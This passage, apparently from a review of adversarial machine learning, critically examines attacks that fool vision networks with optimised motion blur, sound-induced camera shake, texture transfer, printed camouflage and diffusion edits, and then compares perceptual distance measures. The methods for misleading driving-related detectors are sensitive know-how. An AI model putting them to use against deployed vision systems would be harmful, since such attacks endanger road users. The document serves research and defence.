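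The per-pixel version beats TIDIM on all nine models, but this is hardly evidence about motion blur, because no camera movement could produce its images. The attacks also differ in how much they change an image. The noise attacks limit the change in each pixel value, while ABBA limits shifts and weights, so their success rates don't show how they would compare if their changes were equally visible. Guo and colleagues therefore also compared the attacks using an automatic naturalness score.

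The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that training on noise does not protect a network against blur. ABBA succeeded more often on the defended Inc-v3ens4 than on the undefended Inception-v4 (48.7% vs. 31.2%), while MI-FGSM succeeded much less often (17.4% vs. 47.1%).

Guo and colleagues also tried to explain why their adversarial pictures transfer. For each of the four undefended networks, they computed which part of each picture was responsible for the error. These parts matched more closely across networks for ABBA than for the noise attacks FGSM (the original single-step attack) and MI-FGSM. Blur may damage something that all four networks rely on, whereas noise exploits the weak spots of one. But this test used different implementations of the two noise attacks from the main experiment, and ABBA transferred better than both. In the main experiment, both noise attacks transferred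 better than ABBA to all three undefended networks, so the explanation concerns an advantage that the main results do not show.

### Can a moving camera produce the blur?

The attacks described so far all edit image files. An attacker who can edit the file has little need for a realistic blur, so ABBA would be more worrying if someone could produce the same pictures by moving a camera.

To test this, Guo and colleagues had to give up part of the attack. They set all weights to 1/N because they could not control the weights with a real camera. In principle, a camera can produce uneven weights by slowing down at some points along its path, but someone would have to control its speed within a single exposure. They also made the object and the background share one shift, since moving the camera moves both. They used the distance to the object and the properties of the lens to convert a shift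 in the picture into a camera movement.

The main test took place in AirSim, a simulator that can position a virtual camera exactly. Guo and colleagues used a simulated neighbourhood with 70 cars and picked a view of each car that a network classified correctly. They computed an adversarial blur, moved the camera along the corresponding straight line while taking N pictures, and averaged these. They then ran four networks on both the digitally blurred picture and the one from the moving camera:

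| Blur computed on Inception-v3 | Inception-v3 | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | Xception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital blur | 97.6% | 87.8% | 82.9% | 90.2% |
| Moving camera | 85.3% | 9.7% | 14.6% | 11.0% |

(The percentages do not fit 70 pictures, but all of them fit 82 to within a tenth of a point, so some cars may have appeared more than once.)

The moving camera fooled Inception-v3 almost as often as the digital blur did, but it hardly ever fooled the other three networks. Guo and colleagues don't explain why, but the loss of the tunable weights seems the most likely cause. With free weights, the attack can concentrate on a few copies that lie far apart and give a car doubled outlines, like the dot that became two dots. These false edges might well confuse other networks too. With equal weights, the attack can only smear the car along a line. It stops at the first smear that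 makes Inception-v3 fail, so a network that tolerates slightly more smearing will still give the right answer.

The experiments on photographs suggest that this is only part of the explanation. The success rate on Inception-v4 was 57% of the rate on Inception-v3 with equal weights (20.8% against 36.4%) and 48% with tuned weights (31.1% against 65.3%). Equal weights made the blur less effective overall, but a picture that fooled Inception-v3 was no less likely to fool Inception-v4. For the moving camera in the simulator, the same ratio was only 11%.

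It is also unclear whether the digital blur in the simulator had tuned weights, because the description of the test refers to the version with equal weights. If both kinds of picture had equal weights, the difference must come from the movement. A camera that moves sideways shifts a nearby car further across the picture than the house behind it, while digital blur shifts everything by the same distance.

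The choice of views may also have contributed. If Guo and colleagues selected views that Inception-v3 only just classified correctly, a light smear would change its prediction without affecting the other networks. This would fit another puzzling result, that equal-weight blur fooled Inception-v3 on 85.3% of the simulated views but only 36.4% of the photographs. These explanations could be separated fairly easily by digitally blurring the same simulated views, once with equal and once with tuned weights, and running all four networks on the results.

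Guo and colleagues also tested their attack with a real camera. They photographed a cup with a mobile phone, computed an adversarial blur for Inception-v3, and then took a second picture with a longer exposure while moving the phone in the computed direction. The network misclassified both the digitally blurred picture and the real one. They moved the phone by hand and adjusted the distance by trial and error, so the attack did not fully determine the movement. A conference reviewer objected that one real example is far from enough, and the supplement shows four more. But a handful of successful pictures doesn't establish a success rate, and without pictures taken while moving the phone in random directions, one can't tell whether the computed direction mattered.

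### Misleading an object tracker

Several of the same researchers later applied the idea to video in *Learning to Adversarially Blur Visual Object Tracking* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2021). They attacked trackers, programs that are given a box around an object in the first frame and have to find the object in every later one.

In video, the attacker doesn't need to invent a movement. The attack estimates how far each pixel has moved between two neighbouring frames (the optical flow), then constructs 17 intermediate images along this movement and averages them. For each pixel, the attacker can tune how the movement is spread over the intermediate steps and how much weight each intermediate image receives. A tracker produces a map of scores for where the object might be. The attack finds the highest score in the background and adjusts the blur until that place scores higher than the object's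 true position.

The main target was SiamRPN++, a tracker based on ResNet-50 in this test. On OTB100, a standard collection of test videos, the attack reduced its precision from 87.8% to 46.1%. Precision is the share of frames in which the tracker places the centre of the object close enough to its true position. On two other collections, one of them filmed from drones, precision fell by about 30 points.

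Guo and colleagues then switched parts of the attack off to see which ones did the damage:

| Blur on OTB100 | Loss of precision |
|---|---|
| Natural movement, equal weights | 1.6 points |
| Only the movement tuned | 20.2 points |
| Only the weights tuned | 34.4 points |
| Both tuned | 41.7 points |

The pattern resembles the one for ABBA. Ordinary motion blur is nearly harmless to this tracker, and the tuned weights cause most of the damage. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that these weights also produce visible artefacts, as expected when every pixel has its own weights, as in the per-pixel version of ABBA. Tuning the movement harms the tracker more than it seemed to harm the image classifiers, perhaps because here each pixel can also move at its own uneven pace.

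Optimising the blur takes about 0.66 seconds per frame, far too long for live video, so the attack changes only every fifth frame. To speed it up, Guo and colleagues trained a separate network to predict the harmful settings in one pass. This takes 0.04 seconds per frame and still lowers precision by 32.5 points, but it slows the whole process from 70 frames per second to about 18.

The motion-blur attacks were much weaker against trackers they weren't computed for, although Guo and colleagues describe their transferability as high. Blur computed for the ResNet-50 version of SiamRPN++ reduced the precision of four other trackers by 0.2 to 12.3 points, compared with 32 to 42 points on the original target. On most of these four trackers, it still reduced precision more than the two noise attacks in the comparison. The smallest losses were on a version of SiamRPN++ with a different network inside,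 where one would expect transfer to be easiest.

### Blur caused by sound

The attack on trackers still requires access to the video before it reaches the tracker. *Poltergeist* (Ji, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) shows how to blur a picture from outside the camera. Many cameras contain motion sensors that measure camera shake, and a stabiliser uses these measurements to shift the lens or correct the image. Certain sounds can make the sensors register a movement that never happened. The stabiliser then compensates for it and blurs a picture that would otherwise have been sharp.

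The targets were object detectors, which draw a box around each object in a scene and label it. Ji and colleagues assumed that the attacker sees only a detector's labels and confidence scores, so they searched for suitable blurs without gradients. A camera's false movement has only a few settings, which makes this feasible. They first simulated the blur on 200 street scenes from each of two driving collections, with five detectors, one of them from the driving system Apollo. They then recorded videos with a phone in a moving car while a loudspeaker in the same car disturbed its stabiliser, and ran one of the detectors on them:

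| Goal | Simulated blur | Phone in a moving car |
|---|---|---|
| Hide an object | 100% | 95% to 100% |
| Make the detector see an object of any class | 70% to 98% | not among the goals |
| Make the detector see an object of a chosen class | 17% to 46% | 17% to 76% |
| Change an object's label to any other | 67% to 100% | not among the goals |
| Change an object's label to a chosen one | 17% to 34% | 15% to 81% |

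The rates from the car are calculated over 1,800 frames, but these come from only 12 five-second videos. Frames from the same video are very similar, so the experiment amounts to 12 trials, and the rates are less precise than they look. The scene and the chosen label also differed in each trial, which may explain why the rates vary so widely.

A strong enough blur will hide anything, so a 100% success rate for hiding objects is less surprising than it seems. In one of Ji and colleagues' examples, a detector still finds a car after a slight blur and loses it after a medium one. Their definition of success does not require that a person could still recognise the object, so some of these pictures are probably too blurred to count as adversarial. This makes little difference for safety, because a vehicle that fails to detect the car in front of it is dangerous even if a human driver could not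 have seen it either. The induced objects are clearer machine errors, because detectors in the example scenes found a person, a boat and a car in blurred areas where a human viewer sees nothing recognisable.

An attacker can use sound to affect the camera without touching it, but has much less control than ABBA has over its weights. The attacker must also know the camera model and be able to get sound to the camera's sensors.

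In *Giving AI a Headache*, Villavicencio-Garduño, Eren and colleagues (2026) tested whether sound could disrupt a newer detector, YOLO11, using a webcam with no stabiliser. They filmed 100 photographs on a screen while the sound shook the camera. The most disruptive sounds lowered the detection rate by nearly 10%, and the detector missed objects, mislabelled them or found some that were not there. The effect was much weaker than in the experiments with stabilisers. The camera was also mounted directly on the loudspeaker, so the result is little evidence about an attack from across a street. They did not tune the blur to the detector, so the result is better evidence of how well YOLO11 tolerates a shaking camera than of the worst that motion blur can do to it.

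*Poltergeist* also influenced *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026), which tests driving systems that combine camera and radar. Four of its eight camera attacks are motion blurs (horizontal, vertical, radial and rotational), but their form and strength are preset, not optimised against the model. There appears to be no attack published in 2025 or 2026 that uses gradients to optimise motion blur against a model, although one may have gone unnoticed. Recent vision-language models lose a few points of accuracy under ordinary blur, but nobody seems to have measured how much more they would lose if the blur's weights were tuned.

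## Can changing an image's texture change the predicted class?

Changing an image's texture can change the predicted class, but it is much less clear how often this happens without help from an adversarial optimiser. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (Bhattad, Chong and colleagues, 2019) describes tAdv, an attack that transfers texture from an image of one class to an image of another. tAdv made ResNet-50 predict the attacker's chosen label in about 98% to 99% of cases, but it also uses the network's gradients to push the image directly towards that label. Without this push, the researchers reported a success rate of 25%, and there is some doubt about that figure.

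### Writing a texture down as numbers

To transfer a texture, a program needs a description of it that doesn't depend on where things are in the picture. Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, took theirs from VGG-19. A filter's grid of responses is its feature map. For every pair of filters i and j in a layer, they computed

G(i, j) = Σ F(i, k) × F(j, k), summed over all positions k

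where F(i, k) is the response of filter i at position k. The table of all these sums is the layer's Gram matrix. An entry is large when two filters respond strongly in the same places.

Take a layer with only two filters and four positions. Suppose filter A responds to dark stripes and filter B to orange:

A: 2, 0, 1, 0

B: 1, 0, 3, 0

The entry for A and B is 2×1 + 0×0 + 1×3 + 0×0 = 5. The entry for A with itself is 2² + 1² = 5, and for B with itself 1² + 3² = 10. Now reverse the order of the positions in both maps, as if someone had flipped the picture:

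A: 0, 1, 0, 2

B: 0, 3, 0, 1

All the entries stay the same, because each sum contains the same products in a different order. But if only B moves, to 0, 1, 0, 3, while A stays at 2, 0, 1, 0, the entry for A and B drops from 5 to 0. This picture has as much striping and as much orange as before, but no longer in the same places. The Gram matrix therefore records which features occur together and discards where they occur. (It is not quite a table of correlations, since it doesn't subtract each filter's average response.)

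Gatys and colleagues tested the description by generating textures from it. They started with random noise and used gradient descent to change the pixels until the Gram matrices matched those of a sample texture. Matching only the first layer produced little better than noise. Matching layers up to the fourth pooling step produced images almost indistinguishable from natural textures, although very regular patterns such as brick walls sometimes failed. A network with random weights did not work at all, so the description depends on what VGG-19 learned from photographs.

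When Gatys and colleagues applied the method to a photograph of a scene, they got a jumbled version that kept small regions intact but lost the overall arrangement. Adding deeper layers, whose units respond to larger patches, made the intact regions larger. The sizes of VGG-19's filters and pooling steps imply that a unit after the fourth pooling step can respond to an area 124 pixels across, more than half the width of a 224-pixel image. At that depth, a "feature" could be an eye or a wheel. Gram matrices discard where such a part appears in the image but keep the arrangement of lines within it, so they capture more than texture in the ordinary sense, such as fur or elephant skin.

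Gatys and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to name the object in ImageNet pictures using only the Gram matrix of the last pooling layer. The correct label was among its five highest-scoring labels for 87.7% of the pictures, compared with 88.6% for the complete network. They concluded that the network can identify an object without information about where its features are. But units in this layer can respond to an area 268 pixels across, larger than the whole picture, so the result doesn't show that fine surface patterns are nearly enough to identify an object.

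Researchers still use this description. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (2026), for example, studies the Gram matrices that several CNNs produce.

### How tAdv transfers a texture

The attack starts with a victim image, which the network classifies correctly, and a target class. Bhattad and colleagues take the texture from the image of the target class that is closest to the victim in a network's feature space. If the victim already shares many features with this source, a smaller change is enough to match its texture. Randomly chosen source images also worked, but the changes were easier to see.

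tAdv describes texture using a variant of the Gram matrix, which *Improving Style Transfer with Calibrated Metrics* (2019) defines. An ordinary Gram matrix compares filters within one layer. A cross-layer Gram matrix compares the filters of one layer with those of a deeper, coarser layer, after enlarging the coarser feature maps to the same size:

G(i, j) = Σ F(i, k) × F′(j, k), summed over all positions k

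Here F belongs to the finer layer and F′ to the enlarged coarser one. In an animal's coat, for example, the entries can record that fine hairs appear inside broad stripes. Separate matrices for the two layers would record the hairs and the stripes, but not that the hairs lie inside the stripes.

Five layers of VGG-19 give four such matrices, each pairing a layer with the next one. These have 434,176 entries, compared with 610,304 in the five ordinary Gram matrices. But an ordinary Gram matrix is symmetric, so the entry for A and B equals the entry for B and A, and the five matrices contain only 305,888 distinct values. The cross-layer version therefore sets more values, although *Improved Style Transfer by Respecting Inter-layer Correlations* (2018) compares the total entry counts and describes it as controlling considerably fewer parameters. Better-looking results from it would not show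 that a looser description of texture is enough.

The attack changes the victim's pixels to make a weighted sum as small as possible:

minimise a × T(x*, s) + b × J(x*, target)

The first term, T, is the texture mismatch, calculated as the sum of squared differences between the cross-layer Gram matrices of the changed image x* and the source s. The second term, J, is the attacked network's loss for the target label, which a targeted attack lowers. The weights a and b balance the two terms.

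The usual methods for transferring an artistic style include a term that preserves the picture's layout, but this attack does not. The layout survives because the optimisation starts from the victim picture and stops early. If it continued, it would keep altering the surface until the change was obvious. Early stopping limits the change, as a bound on the perturbation does in a noise attack, but it doesn't guarantee that the change stays below any particular size.

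### White-box success and transfer

Bhattad and colleagues tested tAdv on pictures from ten ImageNet classes. The success rates of about 98% to 99% are for targeted attacks on ResNet-50, which are harder than attacks that accept any wrong label. But the attack used ResNet-50's own gradients, and noise attacks with the same access also reach rates close to 100%. The more interesting comparison is on networks that the attack did not target:

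| Attack computed on ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|
| tAdv | 24.5% | 34.8% |
| Iterative noise attack | 17.3% | 13.0% |

tAdv transferred better to both networks, but the comparison on VGG-19 flatters it. The attack takes its texture description from VGG-19, so it has already used that network's gradients to change the picture. The noise attack has no such advantage. This would explain why tAdv did better on VGG-19 than on DenseNet-121, while the noise attack did worse. DenseNet-121, which played no part in either attack, gives the fairer comparison, and there the lead is about seven points. tAdv's change was also not limited in size, and a larger change would be expected to transfer better whether or not it resembled texture.

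Bhattad and colleagues also applied two defences to the attacked pictures before classification. These were JPEG compression and feature squeezing, which reduces the number of brightness levels or smooths the picture by combining neighbouring pixels. They report that their attacks remain effective against both. Compression and smoothing mainly remove fine detail, so they should weaken tAdv's perturbation, which is high-frequency, as well as noise. The lack of a limit on the perturbation's size may be enough to explain why some of the effect remains. Testing whether texture survives preprocessing better than noise does would require comparing changes of equal size, or changes that are equally visible to people.

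All three networks date from 2014 to 2016, so these rates describe an older generation of classifiers.

### Was it the texture?

The success rate of a texture attack can't show that the network predicted "leopard", for example, because the image contained leopard fur. The second term of the loss favors any change that raises the target's probability, whether or not it looks like fur.

In the small example with filters A and B, suppose the source's entry for the pair is 5 and the victim's is 0. The optimiser can reduce the mismatch by making B respond at the first position, the third, or both. Many pixel changes would produce those responses. These changes score almost equally on the texture term, but the classification term favours those that raise the target's probability most. The optimiser therefore tends to find a change that roughly matches the texture and also exploits the network's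 weaknesses. Such a change can contain ordinary adversarial noise in the form of fine texture.

In an ablation experiment, Bhattad and colleagues removed the classification term from their method, so that the optimiser only matched the texture. With a texture weight of 250, the success rate was 25%. If success still meant getting the target label, texture matching alone was enough for a substantial minority of images, far more than random damage would produce on a network with 1,000 labels.

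The ablation probably contains an error. The results for the other three texture weights without the classification term are identical to those in the next row, which come from a different setting. Three exact matches are unlikely to be a coincidence, so someone may have copied them by mistake. The 25% is not duplicated, but it is a single value, and the neighbouring values that would normally confirm it are unreliable.

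Even if the 25% figure is correct, it is difficult to interpret. The optimiser matches the texture as VGG-19 represents it, and a person might not see the same texture. It could add faint patterns that change VGG-19's responses without looking like fur, and these might transfer to ResNet-50, as noise often does. It could also add hints of an eye or an ear, because the deeper layers it matches respond to object parts. The network would then be responding partly to shape. The attack also succeeded with randomly chosen sources, including pictures of unrelated classes, which suggests that it does not depend on the target's own texture.

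A better test would replace an object's whole surface without using the attacked network's gradients, and check how both people and networks classify the result. Cue-conflict images, such as the cat with elephant skin, are closer to this test.

### A turtle that looks like a rifle to the network

An attacker can also change the surface of a real object. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) 3D-printed a turtle that Inception-v3 usually classified as a rifle. They optimised only the colours on the turtle's surface, without changing its shape. In computer graphics, this coloured surface layer is called a texture, even if it has no repeated pattern.

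A picture file looks the same every time a network reads it, but a turtle can be near or far, upside down or in shadow. The attack therefore has to work on average over many views. Athalye and colleagues called their solution Expectation Over Transformation. At every step of the optimisation, they drew a batch of random camera distances, positions, rotations, lighting conditions and backgrounds, rendered the object in each, and changed the surface to increase

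average of [log P(target | view) − λ × colour difference in that view]

P is the probability the network gives to the target label. The second term penalises visible differences between the changed and unchanged object, measured in a colour space where distances roughly match what people perceive. λ sets the weight of this penalty. For the physical objects, the method also simulated camera noise and the printer's colour errors.

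They first tested the method in simulation, with ten objects (among them a dog, a sofa and a taxi) and 20 randomly chosen target labels for each. On average, Inception-v3 gave the target label in 83.4% of the views, up from 0.01% before the attack, and the correct label in 1.1%, down from 68.8%. The attack's success rate varied widely between the 200 object-target pairs, with a standard deviation of 21.7 points.

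Then they printed two of the objects and took 100 photographs of each from different viewpoints:

| Printed object | Target label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle (target: rifle) | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball (target: espresso) | 59% | 31% | 10% |

Inception-v3 had classified unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time, so the experiment is good evidence that changing only an object's surface can change its predicted class from most angles. Because the experiment used only two printed objects, its exact percentages are weak evidence about objects in general.

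However, the turtle is not evidence that the network recognises rifles by their texture, because the method does not transfer wood grain or gunmetal to the shell. The colours come from the network's gradients, much as in a noise attack, and the penalty keeps them close to the turtle's original colours. The main difference from ordinary noise is that the colour changes are larger. Athalye and colleagues also made flat pictures that fooled the network under rotation, rescaling and similar changes. The average colour difference per pixel was about 100 times as large on the 3D objects as in those pictures. Athalye and colleagues explain that robustness to a wider range of views generally requires a larger perturbation.

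### Hiding the change in stains and snow

Large perturbations look odd, and Duan, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Camouflage*, tried to make them look natural instead of small. In their attack, AdvCam, the attacker selects a region of the picture and a reference picture with the desired style, such as stains, snow or a faded surface. Everything outside the region stays fixed. Inside it, the optimiser changes the pixels to minimise

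style + content + smoothness + λ × adversarial loss

The style term compares the ordinary Gram matrices of the altered image with those of the reference picture. The content term compares the altered image's responses in deeper layers with those of the original, so that an object in the region stays recognisable. The smoothness term penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. The last term pushes the network's prediction away from the correct label or towards a chosen one.

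The roles of the terms are easier to separate here than in tAdv, because the style need not be related to the wrong class. For example, brown stains on a stop sign aren't the texture of whatever the network mistakes the sign for. People can dismiss the change as harmless staining, while the adversarial term causes the error. Duan and colleagues also found that they could hide the attack in the background, without changing the object's surface.

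When they tested different regions, they raised λ, the weight on the adversarial term, from 1,000 to 10,000 in steps of 1,000 until the attack succeeded. They report high-confidence successes both at the centre of the object and away from it. Because the search strengthens the adversarial term until the network fails, these successes cannot show how much the style contributed. The λ at which the attack on each image first succeeded would be more informative, particularly if one compared related and unrelated styles.

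Duan and colleagues computed the attack on one VGG-19 and tested it on another that they had trained separately on the same data, so it was not fully white-box. This is easier than transfer to a different architecture, because the two networks differ only in their training. For the physical tests, they photographed an object with a phone, computed the camouflage, printed it and put it on the object or in its place. They then photographed the result from several distances and angles. To prepare for this, they included rotations, changes of size, colour shifts and different backgrounds in the optimisation. Athalye and colleagues average over such variations, whereas AdvCam's formula uses the worst one.

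Someone who wants to alter a road sign could realistically print and place a new surface, as the attacker can in these tests. But a test on VGG-19 does not show that a car would misread the sign, because a driving system uses other networks and sees the sign in many successive frames.

### One pattern for every picture

tAdv and AdvCam compute a new change for each picture. Other attacks look for a universal perturbation, a single pattern that fools the network when added to almost any picture. Co and colleagues took this approach in 2019 with procedural noise, patterns that a short formula generates from a few settings. The formula stays fixed, and the attacker searches for the settings, which is much easier than searching for the value of every pixel.

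These patterns are added to the picture at limited strength and do not replace the object's surface, although they may look like textures. In *Towards Imperceptible Universal Attacks on Texture Recognition*, Deng and Karam (2020) showed that such patterns can mislead even networks trained only to recognise textures. They trained four types of network on each of six collections of materials and surfaces, giving 24 classifiers, and attacked them with several methods for computing universal patterns.

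Deng and Karam's own method trains a generator network to turn one fixed random input into a pattern. It splits the pattern into 64 frequency bands and limits each band separately. The limits are based on a model of how well people see different frequencies, and are looser for fine detail, which people notice less. Four of the methods, including this one, generally changed the labels of more than 70% of the test pictures in every collection. Deng and Karam count every changed label, even if the original was wrong, so this figure isn't directly comparable to tAdv's success rate.

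If the limits on the attack work as intended, a person still sees the same gravel or fabric afterwards, but the texture classifier gives a different answer. So when adding a fine pattern to a picture changes the label, the network hasn't necessarily recognised a different texture.

### Edits with an image generator

More recent attacks leave it to an image generator to keep the changes natural. A diffusion model creates a picture by starting from random noise and removing some of it in each of many steps. Pan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SCA*, use such a model to make small edits to an existing photograph:

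1. They add noise to the photograph to produce a series of increasingly noisy versions.
2. For each step back towards the photograph, they calculate a noise map that makes the diffusion model reproduce the less noisy version exactly. With all these maps, the model can reconstruct the original.
3. They keep the maps fixed and change only the noisiest version, from which the reconstruction starts. The attacked classifier's gradients determine the change, and a limit applies to its size.
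4. The diffusion model then generates the adversarial picture from the changed starting point.

A multimodal language model also generates a detailed description of the original photograph, and the description guides the diffusion model throughout. The fixed maps and the description are meant to preserve the photograph's content. In one example, the attack altered the lettering on a coffee cup and the pattern on the coffee but left the rest of the scene nearly unchanged.

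Pan and colleagues report that their attack fools networks about as often as the best earlier attacks and transfers to other networks about as well, but runs at about 12 times the speed on average. Most of the time saved comes from using 10 to 20 denoising steps, where earlier methods often needed around 1,000. They also report that the altered images stay closer to the originals.

They argue that fidelity is a problem in earlier diffusion attacks because a small change to the starting noise can greatly change the finished picture. Limiting the change to the noise therefore does not reliably limit the change to the pixels or the meaning. In one of their examples, an earlier method started from a photograph of a woman sitting in a sled with a man standing beside her, and produced a picture without the woman. Such a picture may fool a classifier, but the attack has changed the scene as well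 as its surface.

Diffusion edits are an even weaker test of texture than tAdv because the optimiser can alter lettering, colours, surface patterns and small shapes at once, and the diffusion model determines how they appear together. To attribute an error to texture, one would have to restore the original outlines and colours and check whether the network still gave the wrong label.

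## How is the perceptual cost of a transformation measured?

An attack that may alter lettering, colours and surfaces all at once can fool almost any network if nothing limits how far it goes. Its success rate therefore needs a second number beside it, for what the change costs a human viewer. Researchers use the word "perceptual" for at least three such costs:

- Noticing: can a viewer tell the changed picture from the original?
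- Naturalness: does the changed picture look like an ordinary photograph to someone who has not seen the original?
- Recognition: does a viewer still give the object its original name?

Whether a change is noticeable, whether the image looks natural and whether its content is recognisable can easily have different answers. If someone makes the light in a photograph slightly warmer, a viewer comparing the two versions will notice, but the new one still looks natural and everything in it is recognisable. Most viewers may recognise a cat whose fur has been replaced with elephant skin, though nobody would take the picture for an ordinary photograph. If camera motion smears a dog into a brown streak, the picture looks natural enough because cameras produce such pictures all the time, but nobody can name the animal.

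The same-label definition of an adversarial example depends on recognition. The common automatic measures only estimate one of the other two.

### Distances between pixel values

The simplest measures compare the two pictures pixel by pixel. Let d(p) be the change in pixel value p, on a scale from 0 to 1. Then

L∞ = the largest |d(p)|

L2 = √(Σ d(p)²), summed over all p

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(1 / average of d(p)²)

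The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) gives the same information as the L2 distance for images of a given size. It is measured in decibels, and a higher value means a smaller change.

In the first section, blur turned the row 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 into 0, 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1, 1. The L∞ distance between the two rows is 1/3, or 85/255, which is more than ten times a common noise budget of 8/255. The L2 distance is √(1/9 + 1/9) ≈ 0.47, and the PSNR is 14.3 decibels.

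The two norms can disagree about which of two changes is larger. Put the same edge in the middle of a row of 300 pixels, and compare the blur with noise that changes every pixel by 8/255:

| Change to the row | L∞ | L2 | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur over three pixels | 0.333 | 0.47 | 31.3 dB |
| Noise of 8/255 | 0.031 | 0.54 | 30.1 dB |

The blur is ten times as large as the noise in L∞ but slightly smaller in L2, because blur changes a few pixels a lot and L2 combines the changes across the whole picture. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, 2018) call blur a well-known example of a change that is small in L2 but large to the eye. An attacker who may choose the norm can therefore make the same blur look large or small.

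Both norms fail completely on a pattern of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide:

0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1

Shifting a striped image with pixel values 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 by one pixel gives 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. A viewer sees the same striped pattern, but every pixel has changed by the maximum amount, so L∞ distance and PSNR take their worst possible values, 1 and 0 dB. Replacing the stripes with a uniform grey of 0.5 changes each pixel by only 0.5, so the grey image is closer to the original than the shifted one by both measures, even though the stripes are gone. According to *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022), removing a few important edges from a photograph can similarly change what people see while the norm of the change stays small.

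In tests with people, pixel norms have matched human perception poorly. In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019), twenty participants looked at a source picture next to up to 20 altered versions and picked the five closest to it. Their choices were consistent with one another but differed from a ranking by the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) reports that no pixel p-norm fitted people's behaviour. It also surveys 32 papers on attacks, 27 of which used pixel norms. About half of the 27 did so because earlier papers had, and a fifth assumed without evidence that norms match human perception.

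### Comparing local structure

Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, assumed that human vision is adapted to extract structure from a scene, and proposed to measure how much structure a distortion destroys. Their index, SSIM (structural similarity), compares the two pictures in small windows. For a window with contents x in the original and y in the changed picture,

SSIM = [(2 μx μy + C₁)(2 σxy + C₂)] / [(μx² + μy² + C₁)(σx² + σy² + C₂)]

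Here μ is the average brightness in the window, σ² the variance, and σxy the covariance, which is high when x and y are bright in the same places. The small constants C₁ and C₂ (usually 0.0001 and 0.0009) prevent division by zero. The score for the picture is the average over all windows, and 1 means the pictures are identical.

With the six-pixel row as a single window, the average brightness is 1/2 both before and after the blur. The variance falls from 0.250 to 0.176, and the covariance between the two versions is 0.194, so SSIM is about 0.91. The blur therefore lowers SSIM by about 0.09 at this sharp edge, while it would leave SSIM unchanged in a flat area.

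Noise has the opposite effect. At the same edge, noise of 8/255 leaves SSIM above 0.99. But in a flat grey area, where the noise alternately raises and lowers the pixels by 8/255, the original has no variance and SSIM falls to

0.0009 / (0.00098 + 0.0009) ≈ 0.48

In a photograph with a lot of clear sky, the structural similarity index (SSIM) penalises faint noise far more than a blur that softens every outline, so it is a poor basis for comparing noise attacks with blur attacks.

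SSIM doesn't solve the stripe problem either. After the shift, y is bright exactly where x is dark, so the covariance is −0.25 and SSIM is almost −1, the lowest possible value. Uniform grey scores higher, at about 0. Zhang and colleagues point out that SSIM was not designed for images whose contents have moved, although people often use it for them.

Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, looked among measures of this kind for one to replace the norms. They collected human ratings of how faithful adversarial images were to their originals, tested fifteen existing measures against those ratings, and published the ratings so that others could design better measures.

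### A distance built from a network's responses

Zhang and colleagues' own measure is LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity). It compares the responses of a CNN to the two pictures instead of the pictures themselves:

1. Both pictures go through the same network, such as AlexNet, and the program records the responses of all filters in several layers.
2. At each position in each layer, it divides the list of filter responses by its length, so that only the proportions between the filters remain.
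3. It subtracts one list from the other, multiplies each difference by a weight for that filter, and adds up the squares.
4. It averages over the positions in a layer and adds up the layers.

As a formula, with y and y′ as the normalised lists of responses to the two pictures,

LPIPS = Σ (1/N) Σ ‖w ⊙ (y − y′)‖²

The outer sum runs over the layers, the inner one over the N positions in a layer, and ⊙ means multiplication filter by filter.

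Suppose a layer has two filters, one for fine detail and one for coarse shapes, and their responses to a sharp picture are 4 and 3. Dividing both by the length of the list, which is 5, gives 0.8 and 0.6. If a blur lowers the responses to 1.5 and 2, the same step gives 0.6 and 0.8. With both weights at 1, this position contributes 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08 to the distance. If the responses had fallen to 2 and 1.5 instead, their proportions would not have changed and the contribution would be zero. Blur weakens fine detail more than coarse shapes, which is probably why distances of this type react strongly to it.

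To set the weights, Zhang and colleagues collected 484,000 human judgements on image patches of 64 by 64 pixels. In each trial, a crowd worker saw an original patch and two distorted versions and chose the version closer to the original, which took about three seconds. The distortions included blur, noise, shifts, compression and errors typical of image-processing networks. In the standard version of LPIPS, the human choices determine only 1,152 filter weights, and AlexNet's own weights stay as they were after training on ImageNet.

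The table gives the percentage of human choices with which each measure agreed. Guessing would give 50%.

| Measure | Ordinary distortions | Output of real programs | All six test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 59.9 | 60.3 | 63.2 |
| SSIM | 60.3 | 59.8 | 63.1 |
| AlexNet responses, equal weights | 70.6 | 65.0 | 68.9 |
| AlexNet responses, learned weights | 73.9 | 65.3 | 69.8 |
| Another person | 80.8 | 69.5 | 73.9 |

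The last row shows how often people agree with each other. If four out of five people prefer the same patch, two people drawn at random will agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. AlexNet's responses do well against this ceiling, even without the learned weights. The learned weights have an advantage in the first column because they were learned from the same kinds of distortion. SSIM does no better than L2. On the output of real programs, some of which remove blur from videos, AlexNet's lead over L2 shrinks from more than ten points to about five.

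Zhang and colleagues don't give a separate score for blur, but they compared SSIM with one deep-feature distance, from the BiGAN network. Patches that were far apart by the BiGAN distance but close by SSIM generally contained some blur. That fits the calculation above, in which blur hardly affected SSIM. For certain noise patterns, SSIM instead gave the larger distance.

A second test measured more directly whether people notice a difference. Workers saw two patches for one second each, a quarter of a second apart, and said whether they were the same. Measures that predicted the first kind of judgement well also tended to predict this one well (a correlation of 0.93 across measures). Neither test required workers to recognise objects. Zhang and colleagues chose small patches partly so that the meaning of the picture wouldn't affect the judgement, and a patch of fur or sky often contains no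 object to name.
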